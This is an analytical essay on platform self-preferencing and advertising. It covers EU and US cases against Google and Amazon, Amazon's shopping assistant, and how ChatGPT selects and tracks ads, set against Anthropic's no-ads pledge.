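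Google says the remedy worked. In June 2026 it told a tribunal that it had acted to end the practices, as Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports. The next month, the Patent and Market Court in Stockholm found in a damages case that the abuse had never stopped, according to PPC Land. The Swedish court's view seems closer to the truth, given how few of the advertisements lead to rivals' sites.

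### The Digital Markets Act

The EU has since passed the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission does not need to prove dominance or harm each time. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and their customers. Article 6(5) bars gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies.

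The rule has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024. The Commission opened an investigation that month, told Google in March 2025 that it appeared to be breaking the rule, and fined it €460 million on 23 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) gives a larger total because it includes a separate fine over Google's app store.

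According to PPC Land, the Commission asked of each part of the results page whether Google was offering a service distinct from search, whether other companies offered a similar one, and whether Google gave its own more prominence. A list of hotels, for example, becomes a distinct service when people can filter and compare offers on the results page in order to book. The Commission identified nine such services, including shopping, flights, hotels, sports results and the games that appear when someone searches for "play solitaire".

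Google replied that search results can legally take any form, including direct answers, and that another company's service is similar only if people would use it as an alternative. The Commission rejected both arguments and compared the services by what they do. It also held that Google treats other companies unequally if, without good reason, it requires them to become its business partners to get the same prominence, because this makes them suppliers to Google's own service. That reasoning seems to count against the shopping auction too.

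Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rivals or users. The Commission answered that it did not need any. Not having to prove harm probably makes enforcement faster, since the 2026 decision came 28 months after the rule took effect, compared with almost seven years for the first case. But it also makes a finding against Google weaker evidence that anyone was worse off. The decision shows that Google still favours its own shopping service, but not how much business its rivals lose as a result.

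The fine was about 0.13 per cent of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, although the law allows up to 10 per cent. The order to change could cost Google more. Google had 60 days to comply, until about 21 September 2026, and after that the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

In July the Commission said that Google was testing changes to free shopping, hotel and flight results, and called them "substantial progress towards compliance". The Commission was still assessing changes to shopping advertisements and sports results. The two sides were still discussing how the rule should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers, which the decision does not cover. Google said it was considering an appeal. In September it appealed against a different order under the same law, one that requires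 it to share search data with rivals, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

### Damages for comparison sites

Comparison sites have also sued Google for the business they lost. On 1 July 2026, the Stockholm court made the largest award in these cases, ordering Google to pay about €1.7 billion to PriceRunner, which belongs to the payments company Klarna (Euronews, *Google ordered to pay Klarna €1.7 billion over search abuse*, 2026). The court held that Google had "for many years, unlawfully favoured its own price comparison service" (quoted in Digital Journal, *Swedish court orders Google pay nearly $2 bn*, 2026). The award is more than two-thirds of the 2017 fine and almost four times the 2026 fine for self-preferencing.

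Google is also paying about €17 million to Heureka, a Czech comparison site, and will not appeal (Dobler 2026, *Google zahlt Preisvergleich Heureka Schadensersatz*, 4 December). In London, it settled one company's claim in July (Law360, *Google Settles Price Comparison Co.'s Search Bias Claim*). Another site, Kelkoo, was still pursuing its case in September and argued that the new EU fine supported its claim (Law360, *Kelkoo Says Google's EU Fine Supports UK Damages Claim*).

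Private claims may now deter self-preferencing more than the Commission's fines do. But these awards go to the comparison sites, not to the people who paid too much because they never saw a cheaper offer.

### Equal treatment and the best result

Google maintains that equal treatment makes search worse. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, its president of global affairs, Walker, said the company was having to remove features that Europeans love, such as instant prices for hotels and flights. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, had already disputed an earlier version of this argument, saying that the law does not force Google to remove anything and that the company had chosen to comply this way. Höppner is right about the rule, which lets Google either give similar services the same prominence or take that prominence away from its own. But this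 also supports part of Google's case, because a company can obey the rule by making its results page less useful.

PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) reports a survey, cited by Google, in which 60 per cent of 5,000 European consumers said they had to search longer than before the law applied. Such memories are not very reliable, and the answers concern the changes Google chose to make. The article also reports a finding by Mirai, a hotel technology company, that hotels in the affected countries lost 30 per cent of their clicks and 36 per cent of their direct bookings, compared with hotels elsewhere. Some of those bookings may have gone to comparison and booking sites. A change that helps Google's rivals can therefore hurt hotels, and guests may gain or lose depending on the prices they pay.

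The Commission argues that equal treatment benefits shoppers by making services compete. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the best products should succeed "because they're better". The benefit to shoppers is plausible over several years, since a comparison site has little reason to improve if nobody can find it. But the rule governs how Google treats other companies and does not require Google to find the shopper the best offer.

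Suppose the shopping box shows a coffee machine at €99, €105 and €109. Google Shopping placed one offer and two rivals placed the others, all under the same auction rules. A small shop that does not advertise sells the same machine for €89. Google has treated its rivals equally, but a shopper who buys from the box still pays at least €10 more than the small shop charges.

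## Amazon: own products, sponsored results and the shopper

Amazon owns the shop, unlike Google, which sends shoppers to other companies' shops. Amazon sells its own goods there, charges independent sellers commission and delivery fees, and sells them advertising. It can therefore earn quite different amounts from two products that would suit a shopper equally well.

Amazon's interests can affect a purchase at three points. When someone searches for a water bottle, Amazon decides the order of the results and sells some of the spots on the page as sponsored listings. If several sellers offer the bottle the shopper picks, Amazon also chooses which of them gets the Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons.

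### Whether Amazon ranks its own brands higher

Amazon sells products such as batteries, clothes and cables under its own brands, including Amazon Basics. It told Congress in 2019 that it does not consider whether it owns a brand when ranking search results. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology companies, tested this by analysing the first page of results for 3,492 popular searches. Amazon routinely placed its own brands, and brands sold only on Amazon, above competitors with better ratings and more reviews.

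Slashdot's *Amazon Puts Its Own 'Brands' First*, which reposts part of the investigation, adds that star ratings and review counts predicted the top product little better than a coin toss. Knowing only whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive predicted it correctly about seven times in ten. In a survey of 1,000 adults for The Markup, only 17 per cent thought that Amazon put its own products first, while half expected the first unsponsored result to be the cheapest, best rated or best selling.

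Ratings and reviews leave out a lot that matters to shoppers, including price and delivery time. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) compares products within the same search, adjusting for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the title matched the search. The data cover 228,281 results from 3,019 real searches by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States, who were recruited to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw.

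| Comparison | Amazon brands ranked higher by | Sponsored products ranked higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Same search, no other adjustment | 6.2 places | 7.1 places |
| Adjusted for price, reviews, delivery and so on | 3.8 places | 6.6 places |
| Adjusted, only searches that returned an Amazon brand | 2.9 places | 8.3 places |

The adjustment removes more than a third of the original advantage, because Amazon's brands tend to be cheap and well reviewed. The remaining advantage of 3.8 places is still more than half that of sponsored products. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage of this kind, so Amazon is unlikely to be simply favouring familiar names.

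But Farronato and colleagues could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and high sales might justify the better positions. They also point out that ranking Amazon's brands higher does not necessarily hurt shoppers. Those brands were about 30 per cent cheaper than similar products, so ranking them higher may save people money. Only 1.3 per cent of results were Amazon brands, which also limits how much harm their ranking could do.

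Other researchers disagree about how large the advantage is, or whether it exists. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) measured products' visibility across the whole site instead of in particular searches. It compared Amazon Basics products with similar brands from independent sellers, and checked whether a product became more visible when Amazon itself held the Buy Box. In three countries, it found almost no evidence of self-preferencing.

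The economist Joel Waldfogel found a much larger gap in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, which covers more than 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's products ranked on average 24 places higher than other products with similar basic characteristics. In a later version, Waldfogel (2024) accepted that such comparisons may not prove bias, because Amazon's products may have important qualities missing from the data.

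After the European Union designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, the advantage of Amazon's products in Waldfogel's data fell from about 30 places to 20, while other major brands kept their positions. The timing of this drop is harder to explain by quality. Amazon's products also began disappearing from search results as American and European regulators increased their scrutiny, according to MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says*. Amazon probably gave its brands some help, but if it responded to regulators by hiding cheap batteries and cables, some shoppers may have paid more.

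Amazon can also promote its own brands in ad slots. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) collected more than 100,000 recommendations from the pages of 5,352 battery products, only 17 of which were Amazon's own. On average, each of Amazon's products appeared in 520 sponsored recommendations but 46 organic ones. Any payment Amazon makes for those slots stays within the company, as with Google Shopping's bids.

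### The Buy Box and prices on other sites

Nearly 98 per cent of sales on Amazon go through the Buy Box, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), in which the agency and a group of states accused Amazon of maintaining illegal monopolies. A seller who loses the Buy Box can still appear in a list of other offers, but few shoppers look there. Amazon's own retail business, which accounted for 40 per cent of the units sold in the second quarter of 2023, also competes for the Buy Box.

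While checking its search results, The Markup happened to find that the seller in the Buy Box rarely changed over a few weeks. Wilson, who reviewed its methods, suggested that automatic pricing might be one reason. Another might be that more sellers now have brands that only they may sell, so they compete for search positions instead of the Buy Box.

The FTC's main allegation about the Buy Box concerns prices on other sites. Amazon searches the web for lower prices and can take the Buy Box away from a seller who offers the same product for less elsewhere. Until 2019, Amazon's US contracts also banned such discounts. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust, and it may seem reasonable not to feature an offer that is cheaper on another site.

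A seller can satisfy the rule in two ways. Suppose it charges $50 for a lamp on Amazon and $42 on its own website, where its costs are lower. It could cut the Amazon price to $42, but it might then sell at a loss after Amazon's fees. It could instead raise the price on its own site to $50 and keep the Buy Box, but then no shopper could buy the lamp for $42. The FTC and the states now estimate that Amazon's rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026).

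In December 2022, the European Commission accepted binding promises from Amazon and closed two investigations without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Amazon agreed for five years to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box winner, and not to use independent sellers' private data, such as their sales figures, to help its own retail business compete with them. It agreed for seven years to show a second offer when that offer differed enough from the winner in price or delivery.

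The Buy Box commitments did not cover Italy, where the competition authority had already fined Amazon €1.13 billion in December 2021. The authority found that sellers who paid for Amazon's warehousing and delivery got benefits that others did not, including a better chance of winning the Buy Box. After a court ruling, the fine fell to about €752 million.

Germany's competition authority objected to Amazon's control over sellers' prices. Amazon could hide an offer or deny it the Buy Box if it considered the price too high. This gave Amazon a great deal of influence over the prices of sellers it competed with, though it may also have helped shoppers. In February 2026, the authority prohibited the practice except in extreme cases and ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million in gains. Amazon said it would appeal.

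### Advertisements among the results

Amazon (2026) says it introduced advertising partly because its search results favoured products that already had many reviews and sales, which made it hard for new ones to appear. In its example, people searching for phone cables kept seeing old best-sellers until advertisements showed them portable chargers. Ranking by popularity does have this weakness, and advertising is one way to address it. But advertising helps only those new products whose sellers can pay, and Amazon could instead have reserved some places for promising new products without charging.

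The FTC alleges that Amazon went on to fill its pages with advertisements it knew were poor. Employees called irrelevant advertisements "defects", and founder Jeff Bezos allegedly told executives to "accept more defects" because advertising was so profitable. In two examples Vice quotes from the complaint, a search for a Seahawks football T-shirt brought up one for the Lakers, a basketball team, and a search for water bottles returned buck urine as the first sponsored result. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC says that the number of advertisements on a mobile search grew fivefold in one year, and that the revenue outweighed what Amazon lost by making shopping worse.

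Amazon told GeekWire that the allegation about defects was "grossly misleading and taken out of context". It cited positive customer feedback and a study by the research firm Kantar that rated its advertising the most useful and relevant. The quoted messages come from a document written to win a lawsuit, so they may look better for Amazon in full. The Kantar study compared Amazon's advertising with other companies' advertising, so it doesn't show that shoppers prefer advertisements to organic results.

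A simple calculation, using invented figures for 100 shoppers, shows why the trade might be profitable. Suppose two water bottles cost $20 each, Amazon earns a $3 commission on every sale, and it can put only one bottle at the top of the page. Bottle B's seller will pay $1 per click, and bottle A's seller does not advertise.

| | Bottle A, not advertised | Bottle B, advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 15 |
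| Purchases | 8 | 4 |
| Commission | $24 | $12 |
| Advertising fees | $0 | $15 |
| Amazon's income | $24 | $27 |

Bottle A is twice as likely to sell, but Amazon earns more by showing bottle B, as it would with any fee above 80 cents a click. Showing bottle B is an example of steering, in which an intermediary directs a user to an option that earns the intermediary more but is worse for the user.

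Bottle A's seller can respond by also offering $1 a click. Amazon would then earn $24 + $20 = $44 from bottle A, so the bottle would return to the top, but its seller would be paying $20 for a place that used to be free. That is $2.50 per bottle sold, and the seller has a reason to add some of it to the price. The ranking would be the same as before anyone advertised, so someone studying only positions would miss this cost.

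Amazon does not necessarily add commissions and fees together in one formula. As at Google, an auction ranks the advertisements, and the company separately decides how many places to give them. But that decision involves the same trade-off. The calculation also leaves out shoppers who get annoyed and go elsewhere, and losing them could easily cost Amazon more than the extra $3. According to the FTC, Amazon can ignore this risk because its customers have few good alternatives, which is why the agency's monopoly complaint includes bad advertisements.

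In Farronato and colleagues' data, nearly a quarter of the products in searches that returned an Amazon brand were sponsored. SOC (2021), a coalition of American trade unions that campaigns against Amazon, had earlier studied more than 130,000 results and reported that 28 per cent were advertisements. It also argued that Amazon's labels did not follow the FTC's guidance on separating advertisements from organic results.

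Amazon defends its present system by saying that about 92 per cent of the advertisements it shows did not have the highest bid, because it weighs relevance so heavily. It estimates that shoppers are 58 per cent more likely to see advertisements for products they would consider than if it ranked by bid alone. These figures are good evidence that Amazon's auction is better than GoTo.com's, but Amazon's auction, like Google's, leaves out products whose sellers did not bid, such as bottle A.

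### The American lawsuits

In September 2024 the court rejected most of Amazon's motion to dismiss the 2023 case, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Tech Policy Press notes that the court will consider possible remedies separately, after deciding whether Amazon broke the law.

Judge John Chun will hear the case in Seattle without a jury. The trial is due to begin on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep that date, because a California judge called a January start for another trial unrealistic, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports. Each side answered the other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December.

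On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 state attorneys general filed a second suit, over the price of advertisements. Amazon had told advertisers for years that the winner of an auction paid about one cent more than the next bidder. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land (2026), Amazon began adding its own "soft reserve" after the auction had picked a winner. If one seller bids $2 for a click and the next bids $1, the winner expects to pay $1.01. With a soft reserve of $1.70, the winner pays $1.70. The share of clicks for which advertisers paid their full bid allegedly rose from 4 per cent in the autumn of 2020 to 79 per cent by 2024.

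Amazon says that advertisers never pay more than they bid, and that the average price of a click on its main search advertisements was flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024. That does not fully answer the charge, because a flat price could still have been higher than the auction alone would have set. The Maryland Attorney General's *Maryland, FTC Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme* puts the likely cost to advertisers at tens of billions of dollars.

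The FTC's chairman says advertisers largely passed the cost on to consumers. Amazon replies that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices. Some of the cost very likely reaches shoppers, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The sums are large enough to matter, since Amazon's advertising revenue was nearly $70 billion in 2025, according to Retail Dive.

### Amazon's shopping assistant

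In 2024 Amazon launched Rufus, an AI shopping assistant that drew on Amazon's product catalogue, customer reviews and information from the web. Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping in the United States in May 2026 and in Japan that November. A shopper can describe what they need and set a budget, and the assistant suggests and compares products. It can also show a product's price over the past 90 days, reorder past purchases and add items to the basket.

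The assistant uses shoppers' browsing history and shopping lists as well as what they tell it. They can see, correct and delete what it has recorded about their family, pets and interests, according to AiSeek's summary of the Japanese launch, *Amazon、日本で買い物AIの名称を刷新* (2026). AiSeek also cites a report that more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the past year. The price history can help shoppers even when it leads them to delay a purchase.

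Amazon's assistant, Rufus, also carries advertising. In 2024, Amazon told advertisers that their sponsored products could appear in Rufus, with text that the assistant might write to suit the conversation. MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon also put conversational "prompts" into display advertisements on other websites.

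In November 2026 Amazon began letting invited American customers order by text message. The company did not say whether replies would include advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*). A paid placement would matter more in a text message than on a search page. Searches in Farronato and colleagues' study returned 76 results on average, so shoppers had many alternatives to an advertised product. If an assistant suggests three products and one is sponsored, a third of the shopper's options are advertisements.

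Reordering gives Amazon more influence, because a person who asks for "the usual" may never see a list of sellers. Amazon has not published how the assistant weighs price, sales, Amazon's own brands and advertising, so shoppers cannot tell whether it recommends the equivalent of bottle A or bottle B. They might prefer to use their own agent, but Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users.

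## Advertising enters AI assistants

Amazon's assistant works inside a shop, where people expect sales pitches. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, is closer to the personal agent that Maes imagined, because people ask it about their work, health and families as well as what to buy. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. It promised that they would not affect the answers, and has repeated that promise since, while changing much else about the advertising.

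### Why ChatGPT has advertisements

ChatGPT is expensive to run, and most of its users pay nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing power. OpenAI projected $115 billion of capital spending by 2029. In October 2025, a reported 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 4 per cent, subscribed to its Plus or Pro plans.

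OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended advertising as a way to reach people who can't pay. She said the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Her argument is reasonable, since without advertising OpenAI would probably have to offer free users less.

OpenAI first tested advertisements in ChatGPT on logged-in adults in the United States using the Free plan or Go, which costs $8 a month there (Willison, 2026). More expensive plans have no advertisements, and people on the Free plan can opt out if they accept fewer free messages a day. The main rule in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), answer independence, is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also said it would label advertisements as sponsored, keep them visually separate from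 answers, and not show them near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. By 31 August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the advertisements were available in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

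### From a conversation to an advertisement

In October OpenAI described how it chooses the advertisements, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps. When someone asks ChatGPT to help plan a shared dinner for 20 people, for example, the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the system can match this conversation with an advertisement for party platters even if they share no words.

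A language model trained for the purpose also reads the conversation and nominates advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, notes that the model uses several messages to interpret what the person wants. It could presumably consider a budget mentioned at the start.

Advertisers write "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant, instead of buying exact keywords as they can on Google. These hints guide the matching but do not guarantee that an advertisement will appear. The system then checks how relevant each candidate is and how likely people are to respond to it. It also removes duplicates and any advertisement that breaks OpenAI's policies or the advertiser's own targeting rules, and it spreads each campaign's budget over time.

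In ChatGPT, an auction program rather than the language model chooses the winning advertisement and sets the price. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. As in Google's auction, a more relevant advertisement can beat one with a higher bid, and the winner pays only enough to match the runner-up.

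A final check can block an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, ChatGPT shows it below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. Readers might mistake this introduction for part of ChatGPT's advice, so it could mislead them if it favors the advertiser.

OpenAI selects advertisements with services, models and code that are separate from those that write answers, so a fault in the advertising system does not delay the answer. The separation should also give users some protection, because a model that never receives the advertisements cannot adjust its answer to suit them. But the advertising system does read the conversation, and the separation does not limit what OpenAI trains the answering model to do. Google also kept its search and advertising teams apart, but its advertising executives still pressed for more searches.

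### What OpenAI changed after February

The table compares the February test with the system in October.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 countries |
| What advertisers can buy | Views | Views or clicks, with the option of aiming for purchases |
| How OpenAI chooses whom to show an advertisement | Topic of the chat, past chats, past use of advertisements | Also location and advertisers' own customer lists |
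| What advertisers learn | Totals, such as views and clicks | Also totals for purchases, sign-ups and other results |
| Formats | Labelled link below the answer | Also, in tests, pictures during image generation and chats with an advertiser's agent |
| Rule on answers | Advertisements do not influence them | Unchanged |
| Access to users' conversations | Advertisers have none | Unchanged |
| Plus and Pro plans | No advertisements | Unchanged |

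In May, OpenAI began letting advertisers pay by the click and launched a self-service site for them (OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By August, advertisers could also have the system aim for "conversions", the purchases and other actions they want people to take after a click (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026).

To do this, OpenAI has to find out what people do after they leave ChatGPT. When someone clicks on an advertisement, OpenAI adds a code to the address of the page that opens. If the shop has installed OpenAI's tracking software, its website sends OpenAI a record when the visitor buys something. OpenAI then tries to match the purchase to the click, using that code, other identifying information or a statistical estimate. Buchodi's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* documents this using data captured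 as it travelled to and from volunteers' phones. Each advertisement carried four encrypted codes, and shops' websites also reported which products people viewed.

OpenAI said in February that advertisers would receive only aggregate information "such as number of views or clicks". A total number of purchases is also aggregate, so OpenAI has kept to its wording. But that promise covered only what OpenAI tells advertisers, and the tracking mostly sends information from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI already held people's conversations, and it now also learns what some of them look at and buy elsewhere. This is probably the most important change for privacy since February.

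The tracking also changes the advertising system's objective from clicks to purchases. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* explains that the data help the system learn which users and placements are most likely to lead to a purchase. A purchase is better evidence than a click that an advertisement was useful, because people have to spend money. But it doesn't show whether they would have been happier with an unadvertised product or would have bought the same thing anyway.

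Brands can also upload lists of customers' e-mail addresses, which OpenAI uses to find those people among its users. OpenAI promised safeguards against narrow targeting in February but loosened them at the end of August. It dropped the 25,000-user minimum for lists that advertisers use to exclude people, according to PPC Land (2026), though some lists remained too small to target.

Sources disagree on who sees the advertisements. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May that American advertisers could also reach people who were not logged in, but *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide last reviewed in August, still describes the audience as logged-in adults. If Digiday is right, the rule against advertising to under-18s must be difficult to apply to logged-out visitors, because OpenAI identifies minors from their accounts.

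Deciding which conversations are about health is also difficult. In October OpenAI promoted the results of a campaign by WeightWatchers, which paid 15.3 per cent less per new customer than its average in paid search (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). WeightWatchers could advertise beside a conversation about recipes without breaking the rule, but some people who ask for low-calorie recipes are worried about their health.

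### Advertisers' agents inside ChatGPT

In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents in the United States. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Users can explain what matters to them, ask questions and then follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that OpenAI labels this conversation and keeps it separate from the original one.

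This could be more useful than a link, since a seller's agent may have better information about the seller's products than ChatGPT does. But the agent acts for the business. Someone who has just had disinterested advice from ChatGPT may now be talking to a sales agent in the same app, and a label is a fairly weak reminder of that during a long conversation.

The following month, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced picture advertisements that appear while people wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. OpenAI keeps them separate from the generated image.

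None of this contradicts OpenAI's initial announcement in February, in which it reserved the right to add formats and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT". Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, noticed this immediately and compared the modest first advertisements to Google's 25 years earlier. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people. A native advertisement resembles the material around it, so this plan will be hard to reconcile with keeping advertisements clearly separate from answers.

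OpenAI has also kept control over which advertisement appears. Other companies' software can bring it advertisers and their budgets, but its head of advertising told AI Ad Economy that "we control the decisioning", because OpenAI does not share the conversation with advertisers (*OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*). OpenAI kept this arrangement when it later made deals with two advertising exchanges, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused space (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). The arrangement protects conversations from many outside companies, but it also means that only OpenAI can see why a particular advertisement won.

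### Other companies' choices

Google shows advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI-written search answers, and Microsoft shows them in its assistant, Copilot. Both draw on campaigns that advertisers already run, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. Google and Microsoft therefore extended existing advertising businesses, whereas OpenAI had to build one. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so it can profit from a chat without showing an advertisement in it. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has withdrawn from advertising.

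Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, and that many of their conversations are sensitive or deeply personal. It gives the example of someone who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look for the cause, but one with advertising would also have a reason to consider whether the person might buy something.

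OpenAI can answer that its rule on answer independence prohibits this. Anthropic argues more persuasively that even advertisements kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to maximise how long people use the assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. The rule does not address that incentive. Longer conversations give OpenAI more opportunities to show advertisements, as longer viewing does for Netflix on its ad-supported tier.

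Anthropic arguably gives up little by making this pledge, because it earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, while OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. The pledge therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of superior principles, but this does not refute Anthropic's argument about incentives. A company whose customers already pay is also more likely to keep such a promise. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has drawbacks and says it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit it, so the pledge is a policy it could change.

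Anthropic also overstates its case when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Companies that sell subscriptions want people to renew them, and at Netflix that gave the company a reason to value viewers' habits as well as their satisfaction.

### How a paid tier affects the free one

A company that offers a free service with advertisements and a paid service without them has to decide how many advertisements to show. In an invented example, 1,000 people use a free assistant that earns $1 a month from each, and the paid plan makes a profit of $10 a month per subscriber. Doubling the number of advertisements would bring in $2 a month from each free user but would annoy some of them enough to leave or upgrade.

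| | Current number | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 0 | 50 |
| People who upgrade | 0 | 20 |
| People who stay on the free plan | 1,000 | 930 |
| Advertising income | $1,000 | $1,860 |
| Profit from upgrades | $0 | $200 |
| Total per month | $1,000 | $2,060 |

The company more than doubles its income. If 20 people upgrade after the change, its income falls only if more than 580 of the 1,000 leave. The paid plan protects those who buy it, but it also makes annoying everyone else more profitable, because an irritated user who upgrades brings in five times as much as one who tolerates the extra advertisements. OpenAI's offer of no advertisements in exchange for fewer messages is therefore valuable, because it lets people who cannot pay avoid advertisements too.

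The calculation leaves out longer-term effects. People who leave may tell others, and some would have subscribed eventually. The calculation also assumes that the company changes only the number of advertisements. A company could instead make the free plan less capable, which would encourage upgrades without any advertising.

### Whether assistants will follow search

OpenAI's advertising revenue, at an annual rate of $1 billion from more than a billion weekly users, is less than a dollar per user per year. Facebook was earning $3.18 per user per month in 2022, or about $38 a year. OpenAI therefore has much room to earn more from each user, and its spending plans give it a strong reason to try. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* doubts that the company's promises about advertising will survive this pressure, citing Facebook, which kept running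 fraudulent advertisements after it knew about the harm. This evidence comes from another company's conduct, though the incentive is similar.

Assistants also have more influence over a decision than search engines do. A search page shows a list, so someone who distrusts the first result can try the second. An assistant often gives one recommendation, with reasons, to someone who has explained their budget and worries. This openness makes advertising more effective, as both OpenAI and Anthropic recognize. OpenAI tells advertisers that people describe their goals, priorities and limits to ChatGPT, while Anthropic cites the same openness as a reason to keep advertisers out.

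People can, however, pay to avoid advertisements in ChatGPT, an option Google's founders did not consider in their warning about search. In 2025, 4 per cent of users subscribed, whereas fewer than 0.01 per cent of Facebook's European users paid for a version without advertisements. Subscription income also makes OpenAI less dependent on advertisers than Google was. Even at its August rate, advertising income would have been only about 5 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

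Switching is also easy for a single question, because anyone can ask a rival assistant the same thing and compare the answers. It is harder for people whose assistant remembers years of conversations, since they would have to tell a new one about themselves all over again.

The last argument is that biased answers would destroy the trust that makes ChatGPT valuable. OpenAI reported in March, without publishing the figures, that advertising had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Even if the figures are right, they show only that users do not mind the advertisements they can see. The threat of losing trust should deter a company from obvious favouritism, but much less from a slight preference that nobody notices, the kind of bias Brin and Page expected search engines to get away with.

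Both sides can be right if "following search" means doing what Google did. Google added advertisements, made some of them harder to recognise and measured their results more closely, but there is no good evidence that it sold its organic ranking. OpenAI has already taken some of the same steps in less than a year. It seems likely to keep adding ad formats and unlikely to sell its answers outright, because new formats bring in money at little risk, while proof that it had sold answers could ruin the company.

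### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see where an advertisement appears, how OpenAI labels it and what data the app sends. AI Beat (2026) reported in April on a technical analysis which found that advertisements reach the user's device in the same stream of data as the answer, as separate items placed between pieces of its text. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim of separation, because two systems can write their parts independently and send them through one channel. The analysis reveals little about how either system makes its choices.

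A better test would put the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements, and count how often ChatGPT recommends the brands that are advertising. Researchers could do this because people on the Free plan can opt out of advertisements. They would need many answers, since ChatGPT does not always reply in the same way. If it recommended a brand in 30 per cent of answers without advertising and 33 per cent with it, researchers would need about 3,750 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

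Even that test would miss any influence that reached both groups. If OpenAI trained the answering model to prolong conversations or to mention products more often, people who had opted out would get the same altered answers. Checking this would require access to OpenAI's training objectives and the experiments it uses to choose which model to release. Google's e-mails about search revenue became public only through a lawsuit.

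Existing rules mainly cover what outsiders can already see. A "sponsored" label below an answer appears to follow the advice on paid results that the US Federal Trade Commission gave search companies in 2013. Such a label helps little if payment has affected the wording of the answer itself, because there is no separate advertisement to mark. As of July 2026, Google and the European Commission had not settled how the Digital Markets Act applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

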